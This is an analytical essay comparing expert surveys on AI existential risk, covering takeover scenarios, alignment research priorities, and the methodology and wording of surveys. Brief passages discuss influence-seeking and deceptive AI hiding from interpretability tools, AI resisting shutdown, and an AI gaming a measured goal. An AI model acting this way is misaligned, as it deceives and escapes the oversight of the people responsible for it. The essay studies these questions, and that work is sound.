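| Path to AGI | Will scaled-up versions of present systems be enough, or are key insights missing? How much do hardware, software and data limit progress? How far off is AGI, and how continuous will progress be? If a new approach is needed, will AGI come early, from a few people on the fringe, or late, from large companies? Will there be warning shots, and would they help? Can people choose between different paths? |
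| Actors | Will an established company, a start-up, a university group or a government build AGI first? Will governments play a role, and can anyone get them to play a good one? |

More than half of the list's 16 entries concern the path to AGI, although the conversations began with the difficulty of alignment. The list covers secrecy, governments and the kind of organisation that reaches AGI first, none of which is among Cottier and Shah's 15 hypotheses. It doesn't record who holds which view, and it has no arrows to show that the question about warning shots bears on the one about gradual regulation.

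Some disagreements may not fit on a list of this kind. In the same MIRI thread, one participant thought the arguments had stalled over people's attitudes to high-level abstractions, which are hard to state precisely, let alone resolve, and expected further debate to stall for the same reason. They suggested that critics try reasoning from Yudkowsky's point of view until they could derive his conclusions themselves. Someone who did this might change their answers to a dozen boxes at once without having disputed any of them individually.

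### Choosing the boxes and agreeing what they mean

Carlsmith's is one of several ways to divide the problem. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his argument with different claims. It turns part of his definition of APS systems into a separate precondition, that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A researcher who doubted this could express the doubt directly in the review's version. In Carlsmith's version, the same doubt would lower the probability of the first premise, where it would be mixed with doubts about timing. One reader of the reviews instead merged the last three premises because separating them hadn't helped his intuitions.

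People can also interpret the same question differently. In some parts of Cottier and Shah's diagram, an "aligned" AI does what its overseer intends, and in others it only tries to, much like the difference between MIRI's use of the word and Christiano's. Soares used his own broader idea of AI worth worrying about instead of Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, and he suspected that this explained some of their apparent disagreement. The anonymous computer scientist may have given the sixth premise a very low probability because of a misreading. Carlsmith warned about this problem in his report, and thought it safer for one person to use the premises in their own thinking, since that person can at least keep the meanings fixed.

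One AI expert among the superforecasters noticed that "strategic awareness" could mean two things and gave a separate forecast for each. Carlsmith averaged the two in his spreadsheet because they were distorting the median, so the figure there is not a forecast for either meaning.

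## Surveys of how likely a catastrophe is and what would cause it

Carlsmith and his reviewers estimated the risk of one kind of disaster, in which AI systems seek power and people fail to stop them. Not everyone who works on AI risk has that disaster in mind, and Open Philanthropy had approached most of the reviewers. Surveys reach more people with shorter questions, but few cover this field. *AI Risk Surveys* (AI Impacts, May 2023) counted six surveys of AI experts in general and only two of specialists in AI safety and governance.

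### What would cause the catastrophe

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports the results of a survey sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations that work on AI safety or governance. Of these, 75 replied (56%). Critics had attacked Bostrom and Yudkowsky's original accounts of how AI could end in disaster, and people had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts, but it was unclear which accounts the experts now believed.

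Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability of each of these scenarios:

- **"Superintelligence"**, named after Bostrom's book. A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what we value.
- **Influence-seeking**, from part 2 of Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once the systems are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
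- **Easy-to-measure goals**, from part 1 of the same essay. AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- **War.** People fight a war that developments in AI have made worse, and their deliberate actions cause a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI.
- **Misuse.** Someone deliberately uses AI in a way that causes a catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.

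A sixth option covered everything else. The scenario about easy-to-measure goals is the least familiar. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* illustrates it with a robot policeman ordered to reduce the crime rate, which it does by making crimes harder to report.

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the mean was between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" had a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. Few respondents considered the five named scenarios about equally likely, even though their medians and means were similar.

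Suppose three researchers each divide 100% among war, misuse and takeover by AI. One gives 80% to war, another gives 80% to misuse and the third gives 80% to takeover, and each gives 10% to both of the other scenarios. The median for every scenario is 10%, although each researcher has a different view of the most likely cause. The medians would also be equal if all three researchers gave a third to every scenario. Adding up the medians helps to tell the two groups apart. They add up to 100% when everyone agrees, but to only 30% in the group that disagrees, because the 80% figures are never the median. The six medians in the real survey add up to between 70% and 83%.

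The spread of individual answers confirms this. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%. On average, answers differed from the mean for their scenario by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option, that average would have been about 28 points. Clarke and his colleagues also report that 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. This is weaker evidence, because the six options must total 100% and so average under 17% each. Even someone with fairly balanced views could give three of them 10% or less.

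Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6. Some of the spread in answers may therefore come from people who would have answered differently on another day. A survey that asks each person once can't separate this from lasting disagreement.

The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems themselves take control or drift away from what people want. The 2021 arguments between Yudkowsky, Christiano, Ngo and Shah were almost entirely about these scenarios. Respondents were also slightly more likely to worry most about their own field. According to Astral Codex Ten, which had seen the full, unpublished results, people in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, while people in technical work gave more to AI that pursues the wrong goals. The differences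 were roughly 10% versus 15%.

When asked how their views had changed, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. The rest include both people who raised their estimate and people who never changed it. These answers rely on memory, and Clarke and his colleagues point out that people may have lowered their estimate because they came to expect some other catastrophe to happen first. They may still have found a sudden takeover as plausible as ever.

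### Flaws in the scenarios

*Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (Clarke, 2021) reports that about ten people completed the survey on a call before its launch, thinking aloud as they went. They were good at finding faults but not at fixing them. For example, one wanted to change whether the scenarios were mutually exclusive, and the next wanted to change it back. The scenarios overlapped in the final version, and several respondents noticed.

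More seriously, respondents could interpret a scenario differently without anyone finding out. One might count a disaster as "influence-seeking" only if the AI systems acted together, while another might count any disaster involving several misaligned systems. The organisers would then be averaging probabilities for different events. Clarke doubted that more precise wording would have solved this, since researchers had not yet agreed on how to divide up the possibilities. He recommended more open-ended questions, and thought he should have considered interviews, in which an organiser can check what people mean.

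The team also hadn't registered its analysis plan in advance, so it could have chosen, even unintentionally, the analysis that gave the most interesting result. The wide spread of opinion is fairly safe from this criticism because it appears in every measure it used, but finer conclusions are not. One reader calculated from the medians that work on cooperation should matter half as much as work on hard alignment problems. Clarke's team replied that the respondents were too uncertain to support this calculation, that the scenarios overlapped, and that one kind of work can reduce several risks. Better cooperation, for example, might prevent both war and misalignment.

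The field has no consolidated overview of the published accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. *Solving the Right Problem*, a project of the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, is reviewing these accounts to fill that gap, and eventually aims for a consensus among researchers on the scenarios.

### Bensinger's two questions

Bensinger ran his survey from 3 to 26 May 2021. He had earlier criticised someone for giving a low probability to a class of AI risks on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. He sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives shared it at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). About 117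 people received it and 44 (38%) replied. The total is approximate partly because CHAI's representative gave a number from memory.

Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) covers two questions about how likely the future was to be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. One asked about this happening because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the other because of AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

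Bensinger added notes to specify the comparison for the research question. Respondents were to imagine a world that made a huge effort on safety, for instance one in which ten thousand excellent researchers had the equivalent of 200 years to work on it before AGI arrived, rather than a world that simply received a perfect program. Someone who thought alignment might be unsolvable even with that much effort could therefore give a lower answer to the research question than to the other.

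The mean answers were about 30% for too little research and 40% for AI not doing what its deployers intended, and the medians were 20% and 30%. The table breaks the answers down by affiliation, using the anonymised responses Bensinger published. The percentages exclude one respondent, who gave no affiliation and answered with ranges.

| Affiliation | Replies | Too little research: mean | Median | Not what deployers intended: mean | Median |
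|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 10% | 27% | 15% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 12.5% | 21% | 26% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 17.5% | 35% | 42.5% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| None given | 17 | 33% | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone | 44 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

On the question about deployers' intentions, the lowest answer from MIRI was 66%, and the highest from anyone who named another organisation was 63%. People within the other organisations also disagreed with each other: the ten at FHI gave answers from 10% to 56%, and the two at CHAI or Berkeley gave 15% and 63%. Nobody named DeepMind as an affiliation, so either nobody there replied or those who did chose not to mention it.

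Many people gave a higher answer to the question about intentions than to the one about research because they doubted that research would be enough. One person, who answered 20% on research and 90% on intentions, thought technical research was necessary but only part of what people had to do. Another, who answered 10% and 12%, thought researchers could solve the technical problems and AGI developers could still ignore their findings.

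The survey also tested Bensinger's 2017 prediction that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like his research question. Of the 19 technical or strategy researchers who named one of those organisations, 11 (58%) did. Bensinger attributed part of the shortfall to changes in the field since 2017, but also said it cast doubt on his original prediction.

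### Why a narrower question drew higher answers

Clarke's team had also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The mean answer was 23% and the median was 10%. The team's definition covered any catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including war, misuse and a future in which humanity survives but uses AI badly. It also covered a nuclear war in a world without AGI, if AGI would have prevented the war, although the team admitted that its instructions didn't make this clear. The median answer to Bensinger's question about intentions was three times as high, even though that question covered much less.

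MIRI staff may partly explain why Bensinger's survey gave higher estimates than Clarke's. They were 5 of the 27 people who named an affiliation in Bensinger's survey, against 1 of 43 in Clarke's. Removing the five lowers Bensinger's mean only from 40% to 35% and leaves the median at 30%, though the effect could be larger if some of those who gave no affiliation also worked at MIRI. The two surveys also drew on different organisations. Clarke's went to more policy institutes and small groups, and did not go to OpenAI or DeepMind. But OpenAI's six respondents were less worried than Bensinger's average, so including them doesn't explain his higher figures.

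The wording of the questions probably affected the answers. A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", even if the two phrases are meant to be equivalent. Some of Clarke's respondents may also have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction. One of Bensinger's respondents answered 50% to the question about intentions, but said 15% would be closer on the most plausible narrow reading. Another found the research question a bit ambiguous, and added that a few more hours' thought, or a change of mood, could move the answers by tens of percentage points.

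Bensinger also suspected that the answer format had affected the results. He had let people type in a probability, whereas Clarke's team offered a list of 33 options from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen options were below 10% and only two were above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Clarke defends lists because people reason badly about very small probabilities when they have to supply their own. Both could be right, since a list may help someone choose between 0.01% and 1% but also draw someone who would have typed 40% towards a lower answer. Giving half the respondents a list and the other half an empty box would have measured the effect.

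Social pressure could have pushed the figures either way. Bensinger's respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high, and some had followed the argument that prompted the survey. But one respondent to Clarke's survey recalled feeling odd about giving 65% to things that reputable colleagues might put at 10%. There is no good way to tell how much each of these explanations contributed. Random variation also plays a part when only 44 people reply.

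### The 2026 summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. According to *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, conversations at that year's meeting were meant to help people understand something important, change their minds or make new plans. The organisers polled attendees of the 2026 meeting in February, so the results reflect their views before the meeting's discussions. They published the answers of the 59 who gave permission.

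The median answer to the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine respondents (15%) gave 70% or more. The question was not limited to catastrophes caused by AI. One respondent expected complete extinction to be hard to bring about and put most of the probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

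Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. Some did not count a future in which AI systems run things but human values still shape what those systems do. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Two people who expected the same future could therefore have given very different answers.

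The organisers also asked whether the community working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into particular problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for it. Work on making the future better, beyond avoiding disaster, scored +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, the subject of nearly all the debates since 2019, scored −0.14.

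That last average combines answers from respondents who disagreed about when AGI will arrive. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

| Date by which the respondent gave AGI a 50% chance | View on resources for misaligned AI takeover |
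|---|---|
| 2032 or earlier | Leaned towards more |
| After 2032 | Leaned substantially towards fewer |
| Everyone | Slightly towards fewer (−0.14) |

People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in the expected date account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The split makes sense if people who expect AGI soon think too little time is left to align it.

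People can also want less spending on misaligned AI without considering it a small risk. A critic of the survey suggested that respondents had interpreted the question in two ways. Some may have voted for growth everywhere, especially in neglected areas. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, so that giving more money to one problem meant giving another a negative score. On the second reading, a person could think misaligned AI the greatest danger and still answer "less" because it already receives the most money. Support for more spending was also low when respondents chose up to three sub-fields that should get significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14, behind advocacy and policy work.

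### Who is invited, who answers and what they have read

The same critic thought the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a cluster of views common in effective altruism and its offices in Berkeley and Oxford. The critic estimated that this cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers' reading list also included memos by prominent members of the cluster, arguing for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover. If people were polled just after reading those memos, leaders of the field would seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

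One of the organisers replied that the description of the group was fair for a meeting about existential risk, but that the critic had overstated the influence of the memos. Soon after the memo site opened, attendees' votes decided which memos were prominent, and some that the organisers had highlighted at the start received fewer votes. The organiser had wanted the survey partly because people already disagreed over resources, so many attendees would have thought about the question before. Many had probably also completed the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though the organiser lacked the data to be sure.

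The reply weakens the charge that the reading list produced the result, but it mostly doesn't answer the objection about the guest list. Another critic named five groups outside the dominant cluster: MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact, and Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The critic wanted to know, more specifically, whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest opponents of the consensus, such as Yudkowsky and Habryka for MIRI, and guessed that the meeting would get a middling score. This seems a better test than counting attendees from each group, since a group can send several people who all agree with the organisers.

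Every survey of alignment researchers samples people who decided years earlier that the risk deserved their time. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe, and those who worry about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and go to other meetings. Astral Codex Ten cites a survey from 2012–14 in which people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave about a 20% chance of existential catastrophe, while ordinary technical researchers gave about 7%.

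Some of the people invited to these surveys didn't reply, which could skew the results. Clarke's survey went to 135 researchers, and 60 didn't answer. The median of 135 estimates is the 68th in order. If those 60 would all have given lower estimates than anyone who replied, the true median would be the eighth-lowest of the 75 answers received, and if they would all have given higher ones, it would be the eighth-highest. Fewer than half of the people Bensinger invited replied, so in principle the true median could be anything. Neither extreme is plausible, but we don't know the direction of the error, since people may ignore a survey because they think its premise is silly or because they are too worried to spare the time.

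Some people also start a survey and don't finish it, which is a smaller problem and easier to check. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of general AI researchers reports that 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page. It also calculates that the medians would still have been 5% if everyone who left or skipped a question about extinction had been among the least worried. This calculation can't correct for people who never opened the survey.

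Respondents' prior reading also matters for Clarke's survey. The team told people not to estimate the probability of a scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. That probably improved the answers, but Clarke warns that people who have thought longer about a scenario are more likely to take it seriously, so excluding the others can raise the estimates. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people may study them because they are already worried. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right, and sceptics and believers will prefer different ones.

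### Which figures can be compared

The questions in the three surveys have little in common, as the table shows, so the overall estimates can't be read as a trend, even though they rise and then fall slightly.

| | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | Bensinger (question about intentions) | Summit on Existential Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2020 | May 2021 | February 2026 |
| Replies | 75 of 135 | 44 of about 117 | 59 who allowed publication |
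| Outcome | Existential catastrophe | Drastic loss of the future's value | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Cause | AI, including war and misuse | AI not doing what its deployers intended | Any |
| Deadline | None | None | 2100 |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% | 34% |
| Range | 0.1–100% | 2–98% | 5–95% |

The surveys don't establish that alignment researchers became more worried between 2020 and 2026. The medians of the first two surveys differ by a factor of three, although the surveys took place only nine months apart and went to several of the same organisations. Differences in method and sample can evidently produce a gap that large, which is a bigger ratio than that between 10% and 25%. The 2026 deadline should have lowered the estimates, while including causes other than AI should have raised them.

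Comparing answers from the same people is much safer. Clarke's respondents gave a median of 5% for a catastrophe within 50 years and 10% for one at any time. They gave 25% if people concerned with the long-run future did no further work on AI safety and governance. They presumably meant much the same thing by a catastrophe each time, so they must have thought the work would greatly reduce the risk. But they were judging their own profession, which is a reason to discount the size of the effect.

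Opinion varies widely in all three surveys, and in each a minority of very high estimates pulls the mean above the median. This pattern doesn't depend on whom one organiser invited or how one question was worded, although some of the spread in every survey comes from respondents interpreting the question differently. The true spread may be wider, because all three samples leave out most people who dismiss the risk.

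Readers of the 2026 results compared the summit's AGI dates with those in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of general AI researchers. Half the summit's answers for a 50% chance of AGI fell between 2031 and 2036, while half the general researchers' answers for the full automation of work ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. One reader thought the difference came mainly from surveying different people, and another pointed out that the summit's threshold, 90% of jobs, was lower than full automation. AI progress in the two years between the surveys could also explain some of the difference. A reader mistakenly cited one forecaster's range of dates for superintelligence, 2027 to 2195, as evidence that opinion varied more than the survey showed. That range describes one person's uncertainty, whereas the survey's describes how much people's best guesses differ.

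To measure change in the field, someone would have to ask the same list of people the same question every few years and report how many of the original respondents replied again. Bensinger described his survey as a one-off, and the Summit's organisers used a new question.

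## Surveys of which problems matter, how hard they are and whether work is on track

Some survey organisers have asked how alignment research is going, which parts of it deserve funding and how hard the problem looks, because estimates of risk don't show what people think of the research itself. Some questioned alignment researchers and others questioned AI researchers in general, and the two groups disagree about different things.

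### Alignment researchers on their own field

Berg and colleagues at AE Studio ran their survey in April 2024 and offered to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible reply. Most of the roughly 125 respondents did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem, or that existing projects covered the plausible approaches well. They thought evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) and interpretability were the most promising kinds of work, followed by practical work on existing kinds of model, such as removing deception or making learned goals more robust. They were less excited about having AI do the alignment research, although Christiano, Ngo and Karnofsky had placed some hope in this. Theory came last, a category that included corrigibility and provably safe designs.

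Respondents first rated their own agreement with statements about the field, such as "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment", and later rated whether the alignment community as a whole believes each one. Comparing the two sets of answers shows whether researchers know what their colleagues think. This matters because people act on what they believe their colleagues think. For example, a researcher might drop a ten-year project because everyone else seems to expect AGI in three years. If most of them privately expect it later, many good projects could end for no reason.

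Respondents accurately predicted how their colleagues would rank research directions, but misjudged their views on when AGI would arrive. Most did not expect it within five years, yet they thought their colleagues did. They also expected the community to see work on AI capabilities and work on alignment as incompatible, but most respondents rejected that view. They overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much they valued hard work and the ability to collaborate.

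The difference probably arises because research preferences are easy to observe. Anyone can see which papers, jobs and grants the field produces, whereas people with long timelines have less reason to write about them than people who expect AGI soon. But the respondents may have been less mistaken than they seem. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had worked on alignment for two years or more. They may have taken "the community" to mean prominent researchers at the leading laboratories, and they may have been right about those people. Testing this would require asking both questions of a fixed list of researchers instead of whoever saw a post on LessWrong.

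Berg and colleagues concluded that the field should pursue more neglected approaches, which is also what AE Studio wants to work on. But someone who thinks the field is off track could equally conclude that AI development should slow down, and roughly two-thirds of respondents seemed to support slowing or pausing it. The finding about capabilities is weaker than it looks, because one of the two statements behind it was that nobody should do alignment research with "some probability" of advancing capabilities. Nearly all useful research has some probability of doing that, so a person could reject the statement and still worry a good deal about that risk.

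### Where $10 million would help

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to rank research areas more precisely for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They listed 105 technical areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, many of whom had written papers used to define the areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people rated at least one area, and the instructions encouraged them to rate only those they knew well.

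Respondents gave each area two scores from 1 to 5. "Importance" was agreement that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. "Tractability" was agreement that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged each score and multiplied the two averages, so the highest possible result was 25. The five areas at the top were:

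| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
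| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have fallen to sixth place. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. The broader pattern is more reliable. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm rather than removing its cause.

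This agrees with AE Studio's respondents about evaluations. Theory also ranked near the bottom in both surveys, but O'Brien and colleagues used the word for the mathematics of machine learning, such as why very large networks don't simply memorise their training data, so the two low rankings don't both count against corrigibility. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of tractability counts against any work that needs more than two years or $10 million. One example is eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano's focus in 2022, which is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Eight people rated it, giving it 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability.

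The experts agreed most about evaluation, monitoring and detection, which included all five areas where ratings varied least. They disagreed most about how to put safety mechanisms into practice. The ratings suggest that the field is surer of how to look for danger than of what to do after finding it, a worry Yudkowsky raised about inspection in 2021.

All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales, which O'Brien and colleagues took as a strong sign of optimism. These ratings are compatible with AE Studio's gloomier result, because a field can have plenty of useful work available and still not be doing enough to solve its main problem. The threshold for harm was far below an existential catastrophe, so someone worried only about terrorists could have given the same ratings as someone worried about AI takeover.

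### Whether a deceptive AI could hide

Interpretability did well in both surveys, but its value for preventing AI takeover depends on whether it works on an AI that is trying to hide something. CaML put this question to two groups in 2026. It first sent 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers, who privately rated each one from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). It then published the same statements and one more on the EA Forum, where they averaged 96 votes each.

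Among the public voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel's average was only +0.4, and its answers were widely spread. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the percentage counts every vote above neutral equally, while the average also reflects how strongly people felt. Even so, CaML's chart of the votes shows that most of the public agreed, while the panel was split between agreement and disagreement.

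The panel's comments suggest one reason for the gap. One panellist thought that an AI could evade the tools only if developers trained it hard against them or gave it great influence over the training of its successors. Yudkowsky and Alfour had warned about the first condition. The statement didn't specify how careful the developers would be, so a voter who assumed carelessness and a panellist who assumed precautions could have given opposite answers while agreeing about how the tools work.

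The panel was a poor sample of alignment researchers. Howie Lempel pointed out in a comment that about five of the 14 seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or on whether digital minds can suffer, and that at least two others focused unusually heavily on suffering. He doubted anyone would say that nearly half of the field's core researchers did such work, and CaML accepted the point. The skew shows most clearly on "s-risks", the risk that AI causes suffering on an astronomical scale. The panel leaned towards saying that extra work on these was more important than extra work on existential risk (+1.2), while the public leaned against (−1.2), the widest gap in the polls. The skew probably matters less for the question about interpretability, because an interest in animals has no obvious bearing on whether neural networks can hide things. But 14 people are too few to represent the field on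 that question either.

### What other AI researchers make of the problem

AI Impacts has come closest to asking comparable people the same question every few years. Its surveys present machine-learning researchers with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that the goals people give an AI may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. Russell adds that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources to achieve its goals. A system that ignores something people care about may then push it to an extreme, as in the story of King Midas. Respondents say whether the problem he describes is important. They also say how valuable it is to work on today and how hard it is, compared with other problems in AI.

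The table combines some answers from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Question | Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it important? | Among the most important problems in the field | 21% | 13% |
| | Very important | 37% | 41% |
| | Moderately important | 24% | 32% |
| | Not important, or not a real problem | 18% | 14% |
| Is it valuable to work on today? | More or much more than other problems | 27% | 31% |
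| | As valuable | 33% | 39% |
| | Less or much less | 40% | 30% |
| Is it hard? | Harder or much harder than other problems | 57% | 57% |
| | As hard | 29% | 30% |
| | Easier or much easier | 14% | 13% |

In both 2022 and 2023, more than half of the respondents called the problem at least very important, and more than half thought it harder than other problems in AI. Fewer than a third thought it more valuable to work on now. Answers on importance moved towards the middle in 2023, with fewer people dismissing the problem and fewer giving it the top rating. AI Impacts invited researchers from six publication venues that year, up from two in 2022, but Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

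Answers to a more general question changed more. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had was 49% in 2016, 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Because the question compares the ideal with the present, a steady 70% would mean that people wanted more each year if the field was growing. In 2023, AI Impacts also added finding and reducing bias in AI models as an example in its definition of safety research. The share rose only one point that year, even though the new definition allowed people who cared only about bias to say they wanted more safety research.

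Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts was still describing the results as "coming soon".

It is less clear what respondents meant by "important". One writer, in *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, found it "crazy" that anyone would not place alignment among the field's most important problems. Under another standard in the same discussion, a problem with large consequences is important only if you have "a reasonable attack" on it. A researcher who applied this standard could believe that misaligned AI might kill everyone and still call the problem only moderately important because nobody knew how to start on it. Russell's argument also combines a claim about badly specified goals with a claim about self-preservation. Someone who had seen a recommendation system chase clicks could agree that the argument describes a very important problem without expecting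 any AI to resist shutdown.

### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticised AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters with special access to the future. They thought that asking for the probability of extinction hid the variety of researchers' concerns. Their own survey, the one Karanam described, ran in June and July 2024 and covered more than 4,000 AI researchers. Its central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. A researcher then sorted the answers into 51 categories, allowing up to three for each answer.

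Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control (4.0%) and existential risk (3.4%) both ranked below hype (5.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers come mainly from the people who use it.

The 3.4% depends on how the coders defined their categories. They put a fear that people would eventually be disempowered as AI became more capable in a separate category (1.0%), and an answer about AGI arriving before anyone was ready for it under "safety" (1.6%). "Advanced AI" was also its own category (2.0%). Adding these three categories to existential risk and to alignment and control gives 12%, level with malicious use. That is an upper limit, because some answers may appear in several categories and some had little to do with takeover.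 Even at 12%, nearly nine in ten respondents would have named something else.

The result is compatible with AI Impacts' median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similar loss of control, although the two surveys' organisers disagree. A person can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending human civilisation and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which they already see. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about 11 possible harms, the spread of false information ranked first, and 86% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

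The organisers also disagree about whose sample is better. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 preprint authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 replies, from 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts paid its respondents $50 each, kept its invitation vague and had a response rate of 15%. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation from AI Impacts, told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people who get less email. AI Impacts found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply, but that seniority made little difference to respondents' answers about extremely bad outcomes.

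### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts tests its questions by giving different versions to random groups. In 2023 it asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close, yet the gap has exceeded 60 years in all three published surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that people asked about occupations first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

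Estimates also depend on the form of the answer. Some respondents gave the chance that machines would manage every task by certain years, and others gave the year by which that chance would reach certain levels. The 50% point was 34 years away with the first method and 17 years away with the second. Comparisons between the timelines of alignment researchers and other AI researchers need to allow for differences this large that come from the method and not from what either group knows.

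Rankings can change in the same way. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts picked the three kinds of risk that worried them most over the next five years. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, one of 24 kinds, ranked eighth by these picks but twentieth by rated severity. The difference may come partly from who answered, because everyone picked three risks but experts rated severity only for those in their own area. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top on both measures, although only 27% of the experts put them in their top three.

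In CaML's polls, public votes were most divided on the claim that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. The two sides understood "neglects" differently. Those who agreed tended to compare the amount of work with the amount of suffering, while those who disagreed compared it with how much most people care about animals. Both could be right, since AI safety researchers can give a subject far more attention than the public does and still far less than its scale deserves.

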